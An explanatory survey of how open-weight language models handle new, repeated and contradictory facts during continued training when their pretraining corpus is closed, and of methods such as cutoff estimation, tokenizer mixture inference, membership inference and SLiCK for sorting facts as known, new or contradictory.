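# Knowledge conflicts and hallucination when a language model is trained further without access to its original training data

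## Continued training, unpublished corpora and kinds of factual conflict

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers first pretrain it on a very large collection of text, the corpus, adjusting its numerical parameters, or weights, until it predicts each next token well. Many developers then publish the weights, creating an open-weight model, but keep the corpus closed and say little about it. Anyone can download such a base model and train it further on other documents. Some of those documents will disagree with what the model learned from the closed corpus, and the person doing the training cannot look up where. Researchers study the consequences as knowledge conflict, where two answers to one question compete, and hallucination, where a model gives a false statement as fact.

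### How facts get into the weights

Pretraining has no separate step for facts. A model predicts many sentences better if it raises the probability of "Budapest" after "The capital of Hungary is", and the adjustment that does this is the stored fact. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier findings on how models store and recall facts. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and an early one combines the tokens of a name into one representation. Feed-forward layers then work like a lookup table, with the name as the key and the associated facts as the values. A late attention layer selects the value that the sentence calls for, such as a birthplace or an employer. Researchers have also edited facts by changing feed-forward weights, which *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) counts as strong evidence that facts are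 stored there.

Language models store facts gradually and unevenly during pretraining. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added fictional facts to the pretraining data. Each exposure slightly raised a fact's probability, and the gain decayed unless the fact appeared again. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that, in six checkpoints of the OLMo model, a fact's frequency in the corpus strongly predicted whether the model could recall it. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models also lose some facts during ordinary pretraining while they learn others. A fact can therefore be in the corpus but missing from the weights, so "new" and "contradictory" describe a fact's relation to what the base model has stored, not to what its corpus contained.

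### What further training adds

Continued pretraining keeps the original objective, next-token prediction, but uses different documents. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. *StatLLaMA* (2026) argues that fine-tuning alone often fails to teach a specialist field's terminology and background, which is why people first continue pretraining on raw text.

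*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes the usual case as an organisation that has its own support conversations, legal filings or clinical notes and starts from a strong open-weight model because that model has already been trained on web text. Others want a model that works in a different language, since most training data is English. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) adapted Google's Gemma-4-E4B to Armenian, choosing it partly because it splits an Armenian word into 4.15 tokens on average, against 12.2 for Llama-3.1. A third reason is to update a model's knowledge, since its corpus contains little or nothing about events after its knowledge cutoff. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) give the example of Argentina's footballers, who were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final.

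These projects affect a model's stored facts in different ways. Armenian text may largely repeat facts the model has already learned, but in a language it has seen little of, while clinical notes add new facts and news contradicts some of the stored ones.

### Four relations between new text and stored facts

In a hypothetical example, a base model whose corpus ends in 2025 names Petra Novak as chief executive of Brennick, a pump maker. Colm Daly replaces her in March 2026. Someone then continues pretraining the model on the company's archive.

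| In the new data | What the base model has stored | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| A 2024 annual report naming Novak as chief executive | Novak | Repeats a stored fact |
| A press release naming the manager of a small plant | No answer | New fact |
| A May 2026 article naming Daly as chief executive | Novak | Contradictory fact |
| A safety notice in clipped technical prose, with nothing in it that the model lacks or disputes | Not at issue | Distribution mismatch only |

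Mismatch is a property of the text: its topic, source, style, language or date. Repetition, novelty and contradiction are relations between a claim and a stored answer. An Armenian translation of the 2024 report lies far from an English corpus and agrees with it on every fact. A 2024 newspaper article that misnames the chief executive may match the corpus in everything except one name. (A real change of chief executive always brings some mismatch, because the text that reports it is newer.)

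Experiments show that facts and style can vary separately. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) uses Wikipedia-style biographies of 1,000 fictional people, in two versions that differ only in a university or an employer, so the facts conflict while the style hardly changes. In *MedLLM* (2026), a model learned the style of a field without its facts. Over 1.26 billion tokens of medical text, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell by half, but its score on MedMCQA, a four-option medical exam, only rose from 26.5% to 26.7%, where guessing earns 25%. With about 0.1 billion parameters, the model had few medical facts to lose, so the result does not prove that a change of style is harmless.

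### Why two texts disagree

Contradictions in the data can have several causes, which call for different treatment. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *CONFLICTBANK*, a benchmark of conflicting claims that arise from false information, change over time, and words with more than one meaning. The Brennick example involves change over time, so Novak and Daly are each correct for a different period. A trainer wants the model to answer "Daly" for today and still answer "Novak" for 2024.

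When the new archive and the closed corpus disagree, either may be wrong. The archive may contain a misprint, or the corpus may repeat a database error that the archive corrects, and the trainer cannot tell which from the base model's answer alone. Both collections probably contain errors. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) cites a finding that 25% of unambiguous factual questions put to Google return conflicting evidence.

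Other conflicts are only apparent. Liu and Roth give the example of George Washington, the name of both the first American president and a jazz trombonist born in 1907. An undated web page that calls Novak the chief executive contradicts Daly's appointment only if a reader takes the page as current. Such ambiguity is common; the survey cites work that found it in more than half of the natural questions in one collection. The next-token training objective has no term for truth or dates. Training raises the probability of whichever name comes next in the text, and a date or qualifier helps only where the text states it.

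### Conflict in the weights and conflict with the prompt

The best-studied conflict is context-memory conflict, in which the prompt contradicts the model's weights. For example, a user's prompt might state that Matt Garman runs Amazon Web Services, while the weights contain Andy Jassy as the answer. In an intra-memory conflict, the weights contain both answers, and differently worded questions can bring out one or the other. Continued pretraining on contradictory facts can produce this second kind of conflict without either answer appearing in a prompt.

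Fouilhé and colleagues tested how 31 models respond when the prompt contradicts what they have memorised, for instance by telling each model that the capital of Poland is London and then asking for the capital. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, but rewording the question alone changed that rate by up to 95 percentage points. In a control without false statements in the prompt, the smaller Pythia models recalled none of the book authors, so when they repeated a false author from the prompt, they had no memorised answer to override. Likewise, a model that easily learns a new claim in further training may have had no stored answer that conflicted with it.

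To study how a model processes conflicting facts it has stored, Pham and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-2 XL on both versions of their biographies and another on only one version. They then examined the intermediate prediction at each layer. Uncertainty fell through the middle layers in both copies, but from layer 40 on it rose again in the copy trained on both versions and kept falling in the other. Three further models showed the same pattern. However, the team had created these contradictions for the experiment, and their interventions worked markedly less well on real-world ones.

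Models also behave differently under the two conflicts. Su and colleagues continued pretraining models on contradictory claims, then put a passage supporting the original answer before each question. The models gave the original answer regardless of how much contradictory text they had trained on.

### Three failures under one name

A model shows factual forgetting if it named the right city for Brennick's head office before the training but names the wrong one afterward. If it gives a name when asked who runs a depot that no document mentions, it is confidently inventing an answer about something unknown. If it still answers "Novak" when asked for the chief executive, its answer is outdated, because Novak used to hold the post but no longer does.

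People call all three hallucination, but each needs its own test. Detecting forgetting requires comparing the model's answers before and after training, while detecting outdated answers requires an answer key with dates. Grading with a quiz written in 2025 would mark "Daly" wrong and count a successful update as forgetting.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as output inconsistent with the training data or the prompt. Under this definition, a model that describes a nonexistent Hong Kong bookshop is hallucinating, but a model with a September 2023 cutoff that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics is only out of date. The distinction is useful because a model can avoid inventing an answer by declining to give one, whereas correcting an outdated answer requires new information. But applying the definition strictly requires knowing what is in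 the training data, and Bang and colleagues had to assume that most advanced models had trained on Wikipedia. When the corpus is unpublished, testers can instead use the broader definition, a false statement given as fact, provided they also report which kind of failure occurred.

### Why models guess

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model can predict text well and still invent facts, even if its corpus contains no errors. They consider arbitrary facts, those that no rule lets anyone derive, such as what a particular person had for lunch. They also assume that the model is close to calibrated: claims it generates with a given probability turn up about that often in real text. For a corpus of n documents with at most one fact in each, and on the assumption that all unseen claims are on average equally likely to be true, they show that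 with high probability

hallucination rate ≥ (number of facts that appear exactly once ÷ n) − miscalibration − small terms.

The share of facts that appear exactly once in the corpus provides an estimate of how much the corpus missed. A calibrated model assigns roughly that much probability to statements it has not seen. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous.

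*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to prompts and to answers such as "I don't know". It turns the model into a classifier that accepts a response as valid when the model gives it a probability above a threshold, and tests the classifier on an equal mix of valid responses and random errors. The model's error rate when generating is then at least about twice the classifier's error rate, less small corrections. A birthday missing from the corpus has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so both the classifier and the model fail. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the corpus, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because these recur throughout any large corpus.

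Later training stages could teach a model to abstain, but the same team attributes persistent guessing to the way benchmarks are scored. A benchmark that counts only correct answers gives zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini slightly outscored GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although GPT-5-mini abstained more and made far fewer errors.

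*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a model never chooses between answering and abstaining, because it only generates text. This is fair criticism of the word "guess", but the bound does not depend on any choice, and GPT-5-mini's abstentions show that "I don't know" can become the likelier output. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the narrower objection that the 2025 analysis names both missing ability and bad incentives without separating them by experiment. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two similar scientists in 2,925 questions. Error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%, and many errors remained even where the model had correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the fact is missing from the weights.

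The theory only partly applies to further training. It accounts for a model inventing a depot manager, but not for Daly replacing Novak, because it assumes a single, unchanging, error-free source. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that a "fact" in Kalai and Vempala's framework is any statement the source can produce. Kalai and colleagues list errors in the corpus and prompts unlike the training text as separate causes of hallucination.

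### Mismatch or missing information

One explanation for problems after further training on top of an unpublished corpus is the mismatch between the new data and the original data. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Öncel and colleagues that additional pretraining can harm performance when the new data diverges from the original distribution. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) describes that harm as worse perplexity on the target text, which does not measure how often the model makes false statements. Text from an unfamiliar field also tends to contain unfamiliar facts, and new facts can do damage even when the style stays the same. In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, training on biographies of new people in the same format was enough to erase facts the model had learned about earlier people.

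The other explanation is that closure mainly hides the conflicts. Publishing a corpus doesn't change a model's weights, so two identical copies of a base model, one with its corpus published and one without, would still be identical after the same training on the Brennick archive. Closure prevents the trainer from counting how often Novak appears, seeing which sources said so and when, and mixing some of the original text back in. It can make the outcome worse only through the choices a trainer makes without that information or text. Experiments therefore need to test whether mismatch with a closed corpus causes hallucination by itself, when the new data contains no new or contradictory facts, or whether those facts cause the harm and closure mainly keeps anyone from seeing them.

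## Finding out what the base model was trained on

A trainer who cannot read the corpus can still learn something about it. The easiest source is whatever the developer has published. With more work, the trainer can estimate the corpus's contents from the model's probabilities or its tokenizer, or search public corpora that probably overlap with the closed one.

### Published documentation

Developers usually describe pretraining in a technical report and a shorter model card. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked this documentation for 41 model entries (single releases or groups of variants) from 17 families. They scored each entry on 24 yes-or-no indicators from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford scorecard. The 27 open-weight entries met 5.19 indicators on average. The 14 open-source entries, whose developers also release training code and substantial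 data resources, met 16.07. Part of that gap comes from how the entries were grouped, because releasing code and data places an entry in the open-source group and also earns it points.

Most open-weight developers (23 of 27) disclose the size of the corpus. Only two broke it down by language to the audit's standard, and none broke it down by domain, such as news, law or code. Newer releases often come with less information than older ones: across 24 comparisons between successive entries, developers lost credit for 38 disclosures and gained it for 28. Meta's report on the first Llama model named its data sources and gave their shares, including 67% from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 4.5% from Wikipedia. Meta's later reports have no equivalent list. A developer could lose credit without withdrawing a document, because the audit counted an old description only if the developer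 had stated that it still applied. It makes sense for a trainer to be equally strict when using an old report as a guide to a new model.

Some developers publish far more. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) gives approximate token counts and the number of passes for every source in three phases of pretraining. It also lists sources the team considered but left out. Even so, the trainer can only use a table of sources to work out where to look for Brennick.

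Information about knowledge cutoffs is also incomplete. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot in the sources it examined. A stated date may cover only part of the training. For Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the pretraining data runs to September 2025 and the post-training data to May 2026. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using a model's release date as the firm upper limit on its cutoff, because downloaded weights do not change after release.

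### The EU's public summary

Article 53 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish at least a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. This duty covers open-source models, although the Act exempts them from some other documentation duties. It has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market at that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

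Under the Commission's template, published in July 2025, developers name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by volume of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers also give the latest date of data collection and describe their licensed, user and synthetic data in general terms. They report the amount of text only in wide bands, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The trainer might learn from such a summary that the developer scraped a trade newspaper covering pump makers, but not which articles it took or what they contained about Novak.

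### Estimating a cutoff for each source

A single cutoff date hides large differences between a model's training sources. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines a source's effective cutoff as the date of the version that the model predicts best. To estimate it for Wikipedia, the researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited pages from April 2016 to April 2023, measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version, and averaged the results by month. The month with the lowest average is the estimated cutoff. The method works without the training corpus because it uses the model's probabilities, which anyone can compute from open weights.

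Models trained on the Pile, an open corpus that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, best predicted the version from that month. The RedPajama model's corpus included a copy from March 2023, but the model best predicted versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the open training data and found that more than 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. This was because new Common Crawl snapshots contain many old pages and the developers' filters had missed near-copies. A corpus can therefore contain Daly's appointment and still have far more pages naming Novak.

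A trainer can repeat the test on any source with dated versions. The estimates were stable with 100 documents per month but erratic with 50. Each estimate describes a source as a whole. Cheng and colleagues advise reading the minimum as a range of dates rather than an exact one.

The other approach is to ask about dated events. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) put 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 to a range of models and used an algorithm to find where the quality of the answers dropped. The drop for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came at September 2023, although the paper lists its declared cutoff as July 2024 (*Beyond Passing Tests* gives June). When asked for its cutoff, the model answered September 2021. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had two drops, in February 2023 and January 2025. Several other models also had two drops, which may come from separate stages of training.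 Such a model's knowledge of events between the two dates, such as a company's change of chief executive, would be incomplete.

These tests also have to account for instruction-tuned models that refuse questions about recent events. Grok-4's refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77% around its estimated cutoff, so part of the measured drop could come from caution learned in training.

A trainer who knows the base model's cutoff date can treat everything published later as new. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, point out that with a closed corpus the timestamp is the only way to identify new content. This method is crude. In the web crawls they used, all made after the models' cutoffs, only about 30–40% of the URLs had never appeared in an earlier crawl. The rest were pages that had been crawled before and may or may not have changed.

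### Inferring the mixture from the tokenizer

Open-weight models come with their tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Most developers build it by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token, tens of thousands of times. The ordered list of merges records which pairs were most common. For example, an early merge of a semicolon with a line break suggests that the sample contained a lot of computer code.

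Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, turned this record into estimates of the mixture. They take sample text for each category i, such as French or Python, and replay the merges on it. If αᵢ is the unknown share of category i, and cᵢ(p) is the count of pair p in that category just before a given merge m, then the pair the algorithm chose must have been the most frequent overall:

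Σ αᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢ cᵢ(p) for every other pair p.

Each merge adds more of these inequalities, and a linear program finds the shares that violate them least. On tokenizers with known mixtures of ten languages, the typical error was around 0.015 percentage points. For five English domains, which share most of their vocabulary, it was over one point. The error for languages also rose above one point when the team used Wikipedia samples to analyse tokenizers built from general web text, but that is still accurate enough to tell a mostly English corpus from a multilingual one.

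The bigger difficulty is that the text used to train the tokenizer may not resemble the pretraining corpus. Hayase and colleagues estimated that books made up 23.1% of the training data for the first Llama tokenizer, but Meta reported that they made up 4.5% of the pretraining data. Developers also reuse tokenizers. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5, so only the last 27,744 reflect Meta's own choices, and the first OLMo used GPT-NeoX's tokenizer.

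In *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) estimate how often individual tokens appear in a hidden corpus. Tokens created early tend to be common, and the relation between a token's position in the vocabulary and its frequency looks similar across corpora. The researchers fit that relation on known text and apply it to the hidden corpus. The average relative error was as low as 3%, but it averaged about 24% across settings when they fitted the relation on one badly matched domain. At best, the trainer learns how common a fragment of the name "Novak" was in the tokenizer's sample, but not which Novak the text was about or what job she held.

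### Membership inference

Membership inference, the method that comes closest to answering the trainer's question, uses the model's probabilities to guess whether a given document was in the training data. The simplest version flags documents that the model predicts unusually well. Researchers often report accuracy as AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random training document above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

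Early results overstated how well attacks could identify a model's training documents. One popular benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training documents and articles from 2023 as unseen ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, cite a finding that a simple word-count classifier with no access to the model identified 94.7% of the older articles at a 5% false-positive rate, because the old and new text differed. To remove that clue, Wang and colleagues took a model saved late in its first pass through its shuffled training data, and compared documents it had already trained on with documents it had not yet reached. On Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, none of the six attacks they tested did significantly better than chance. They note that stronger attacks can work, but require pretraining many comparison models.

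In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model keeps no trace of a document it has read once or the tests fail to find that trace. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents on source, length and difficulty, and chose one from each pair by coin flip. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training with the chosen documents inserted. They compared the resulting model with the officially released one, which had seen the same data in the same order apart from the insertions.

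After a single exposure, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85.4% of pairs of previously unseen documents. But the gains varied so much between documents that, even with this ideal comparison model, the test detected only 3.8% of inserted documents at a 1% false-positive rate. Without a comparison model, which someone with a closed-corpus model usually lacks, the best AUC was 0.566. In a smaller set of scientific papers, again using the ideal comparison, detection rose from 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight.

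Collections are much easier to detect than single documents. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been in the training data, or 87 when they used an earlier public checkpoint for comparison. Both figures depend on having similar documents that were certainly not in the training data. Training on some scientific papers also raised the probability the model assigned to others it had not been trained on. When the team compared 13 such papers with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. A trainer checking whether Brennick's old annual reports were in the corpus would need comparable company reports from outside it, and would have trouble proving that the model wasn't trained on them.

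Membership tests can also confuse an updated page with its earlier version. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, fine-tuned a Pythia model on news articles and tested it on close variants that were not in the data, such as syndicated copies. A test calibrated to a 1% false positive rate wrongly flagged 99.7% of the variants as training data. A test calibrated to 5% flagged only 10% of paraphrases that kept the meaning but changed the words. Fine-tuning probably leaves stronger traces than pretraining, so the 99.7% rate may not apply to pretraining data. Still, Brennick's 2024 company page and its 2026 revision might differ only in the chief executive's name. If the model was trained on one, the test could easily flag the other, which makes it least reliable for the pairs of texts that contradict each other.

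### Searching open corpora

A trainer who can't access the closed corpus can search a public one that resembles it. Two common choices are C4, a cleaned Common Crawl snapshot from April 2019, and Dolma, the corpus used to train the first OLMo models. If a claim appears in C4, it was on the public web early enough for the developer to have collected it. A trainer can conclude much less from a claim's absence, because the closed corpus may be far larger or more recent, or may include licensed text. The same public corpora can later supply text for replay.

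Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, used such searches to look for the origins of wrong answers. They divide errors into three types. In a type A error, the correct fact was in the pretraining data. In a type B error, the data contained the wrong fact or one taken out of context. In a type C error, the data contained neither. For one task, models wrote Python programs to answer questions from Stack Overflow, a programming site. The team checked every software package the programs imported against the official Python index, counted those missing from it as hallucinations, and then searched for their names in pretraining text.

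For Llama-3-70B, 21 of 29 such names (about 72%) appeared in C4. Many referred to real things, such as local files in someone's project, discontinued packages, functions inside a different package, or packages listed under another name. The model had apparently reproduced names from real code in settings where they didn't work.

The 72% figure is tentative because it comes from a small sample and a stand-in corpus. OLMo was the only model in this comparison with published training data, and a search of that data found 28 of 73 names, or 38%. The two figures come from different models, corpora and sets of names, so they do not show that Llama copies more than OLMo. Finding a name in a document also does not prove that the document caused the error. Proving that would require retraining the model without the document.

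Other tasks gave different results. When models named the wrong university for a US senator, the correct one was often in the searched corpus, which makes the mistake a type A error. When they described meetings between historical figures who could never have met, the two names rarely appeared in the same document. Facts missing from the corpus therefore explain only some of the false answers.

A trainer who has the real corpus can learn much more by searching it. Ravichander and colleagues used WIMBD, a search tool for large open corpora. Cheng and colleagues indexed nearly 4 trillion tokens with a standard search engine, then compared each match with dated versions of the same page. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's training data for passages of at least 40 words shared with the documents they planned to insert, and removed 156 candidates that overlapped. Such a search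 can miss short or heavily reworded matches. For Brennick, a trainer could count the pages naming Novak, sort them by date and source, and check whether any already named Daly.

### Questions left for direct testing

None of these methods shows what the model has stored. A corpus search could find forty pages naming Novak, and the model might still give no name or the wrong one, as it did with the senators. The model may also have learned of the appointment from a page that no search of a stand-in corpus would find. The trainer therefore has to test the model on each of the archive's claims.

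A single question is not enough to find out what a base model was trained on. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which redrew the country's local units. When the question had no date, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer in 89–100% of cases, even for units whose change they had learned. Those answers would lead someone to conclude that the models had never learned of the reform, but mentioning it in the question would make them seem up to date. Similarly, a base model that answers "Novak" may also have learned Daly's name, and could give it when asked about the chief executive after March 2026.

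## Sorting the new data into known, new and contradictory facts

A trainer can sort the claims in an archive by questioning the base model before further training. The trainer extracts claims from a sample of documents, turns each claim into a question, collects many answers from the model and compares them with the archive's answer. Each step introduces errors, some of which look exactly like contradictions between the model and the archive.

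### From documents to questions

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, turned text into checkable claims. They sampled 10,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 to 320 characters and had GPT-4o split them into atomic facts, short statements that make sense alone and carry one piece of information. This produced 89,300 facts, about nine per passage. Annotators later compared 1,880 of them with their source paragraphs and kept only 955. The share rejected is probably higher than usual, because the team had selected these facts as possible contradictions, and a misread sentence is more likely than a correct one to contradict something. So it is worth rereading the source of any claim labelled "contradictory".

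Some training data, such as Alpaca, a set of instructions with model answers, contains facts only incidentally. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) had a language model flag the Alpaca examples that carried factual knowledge, then generated short test questions for those examples.

The sentence "Daly has led the company since March" from the Brennick archive becomes the question "Who is the chief executive of Brennick, the pump maker?" The trainer records "Colm Daly" as the reference answer, along with the document's date. The question has to identify its subject without the document, and it should have only one right answer. If the trainer asks for "a director of Brennick", the model can name a different director and still be right.

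### SLiCK

The best-known way of grading the answers is SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), which Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* A base model has not been trained to follow instructions, so they put four solved questions of the same kind before each new one, using ten random sets of four examples in turn. From each of the ten prompts they took one greedy answer, built by choosing the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers sampled with a temperature of 0.5. (Temperature controls how far sampling strays from the most probable token.) The class depends on the share of the question's 170 answers that match the reference.

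| Class | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not needed | Founder of Science of Mind: always Ernest Holmes |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not needed | Capital of Toledo District: sometimes Punta Gorda (correct), sometimes Belmopan |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | Scott McGrew's work: "journalist" (correct) appears only among the samples |
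| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Location of Benedict, in Hubbard County: Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas |

Gekhman and colleagues applied this to Google's PaLM 2-S and a large set of questions built from the Wikidata database. The classes held 24%, 23%, 17% and 36% of the questions, in the order of the table. To check the Unknown class, they fine-tuned the model on other facts and tested it again. It answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown questions correctly, so few of those labels were plainly wrong. More answerable questions were labelled Unknown when they used fewer than ten prompts, or when they used a method that needs less computation, which shows the model a proposed answer and asks whether it is true.

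Kaplan and colleagues used a variant with 20 runs per question, each with three randomly chosen example questions. They dropped the two middle classes and kept only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts, so that their experiment had clearly distinct groups to compare. But a trainer has to decide what to do with the whole archive, including facts the model gets right only some of the time.

### What "Unknown" leaves out

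SLiCK records whether each answer matches the reference, but not what the wrong answers were. If the reference is "Daly", a model that answers "Novak" 170 times gets the same label as a model that gives 170 different wrong names. Only the first model has a stored answer that the archive contradicts. A trainer needs to tell these cases apart because contradictory facts can damage a model's other knowledge much more than new facts can.

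Gekhman and colleagues considered creating unknown facts by giving real people false birthplaces. They decided against it because, if a model has stored Honolulu as Barack Obama's birthplace, a different birthplace would be an update rather than a new fact. They used true facts instead, which makes contradictions rarer but can't exclude them, since a model may have stored an outdated or mistaken answer.

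Contradictions can also end up in the other classes. If the model samples "Daly" once and "Novak" 159 times, and all ten greedy answers are "Novak", the fact counts as WeaklyKnown.

### Reading 20 answers

The trainer can recover the missing information by keeping the wrong answers and counting them. In this invented example, the base model answers each of four questions 20 times:

| Question about Brennick | Archive's answer | The model's 20 answers | Likely status |
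|---|---|---|---|
| City of its head office | Ghent | Ghent 18, two other cities | Known |
| Manager of a small plant | Ines Varga | 15 different names, none more than twice; "I don't know" 3 | New |
| Chief executive | Colm Daly | Petra Novak 16, four other names once each | Contradictory |
| Finance director | Tomas Reyl | Tomas Reyl 9, Lena Orth 8, three other names | Possible stored conflict |

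Wrong answers that vary from sample to sample suggest that the model has stored nothing about the fact. If it repeats one answer that differs from the archive's, that suggests a contradiction between the archive and what the model has stored. This rule is inferred from how sampling works and has not been validated, and it can fail in several ways.

A model can give the same answer repeatedly without having stored the fact. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, point out that a model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored her birthplace or because her name looks Swedish. The Toledo District answers might also be guesses, since Belmopan is the capital of Belize, where the district is. One control is to ask the same question about an invented person or company with a similar name. If the model gives the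 same answer, the repetition is only weak evidence that it has stored the fact.

Sampling at a low temperature exaggerates how often a model repeats its most likely answer. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model gives one single-token answer a probability of 40% and six others 10% each. At a temperature of 0.5, the leading answer appears about 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 6 × 0.01) = 73% of the time. A trainer counting answers should therefore sample at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Answers also repeat more when a question has few possible answers. If there are only two, one of them must appear at least ten times in 20 samples.

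Twenty answers is also a small sample. If 10 of the 20 agree, the 95% confidence interval for that answer's true share is 27% to 73%. If 16 agree, it is 56% to 94%, so "Novak" is clearly the model's main answer, but the finance director's case needs more samples.

### A statistical version

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KScope*, classify a model's knowledge with a sequence of statistical tests instead of judging it by eye. They write 20 paraphrases of each question and collect 100 answers at a temperature of 1. They class the knowledge as absent if significantly more than half of the answers are refusals or other invalid responses, or if the valid answers are indistinguishable from random guessing among the options. Otherwise, further tests discard the less probable options until two remain, then check whether one of these is significantly ahead. If one is, the knowledge is consistent,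 and if not, it is conflicting. Consistent and conflicting knowledge can each be correct or wrong, so there are five classes including absent knowledge.

If the trainer uses the archive's answer as the reference, "consistent wrong" corresponds to a contradictory fact and "absent" to a new one. "Conflicting correct" means that the model has stored both the archive's answer and a rival. ("Wrong" here only means different from the archive, which may itself be mistaken.)

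A general uncertainty score would not separate these cases. Xiao and colleagues compare a model that splits its answers 45%, 45% and 10% with one that splits them 60%, 20% and 20%. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is about 1.37 bits for both, even though the first model has two competing answers and the second has one clear favourite.

In a trial of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on medical questions, the classes became stable at about 100 answers over 20 paraphrases. Twenty answers are therefore suitable for a first screening, with more samples for unclear cases. Xiao and colleagues tested only questions with three fixed options, although they describe how to group free answers by meaning. Picking a name from a list is easier than producing it, and the list has to include the model's stored answer. A trainer could ask the open question first, then build the options from the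 most common replies and the archive's answer.

### Sorting by activations and gradients

Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, classify facts from the model's activations and gradients, so the model doesn't have to answer any questions. They run a statement through the model once and record the activations, which are the values each layer computes. They then run a backward pass, without changing the weights, to get the gradients, which measure how the model's prediction error would change with each weight. For each layer, they summarise the activations and the gradients by their mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and three quartiles. They train standard classifiers, a support vector machine and a random forest, to sort statements using these summaries.

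Clemente and colleagues took known and contradictory facts from CounterFact, a dataset of about 17,000 simple facts with false counterparts, and used OpenAI models to generate the new ones. They aimed for 1,000 facts per class but found only 600 known facts for the pretrained GPT-2 small. The best classifier reached 94.7% accuracy on that model, where guessing would get little more than a third right, and 99.5% on a copy fine-tuned on the known facts. The team thinks this copy had partly overfitted the known facts, so those facts would produce almost no gradient and be easy to recognise.

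The 94.7% result also relied on comparing each statement's activations and gradients with totals accumulated during earlier training. Someone working from downloaded weights normally doesn't have those totals. A random forest without them scored 92.8%, which is a more realistic figure when the original training data isn't available.

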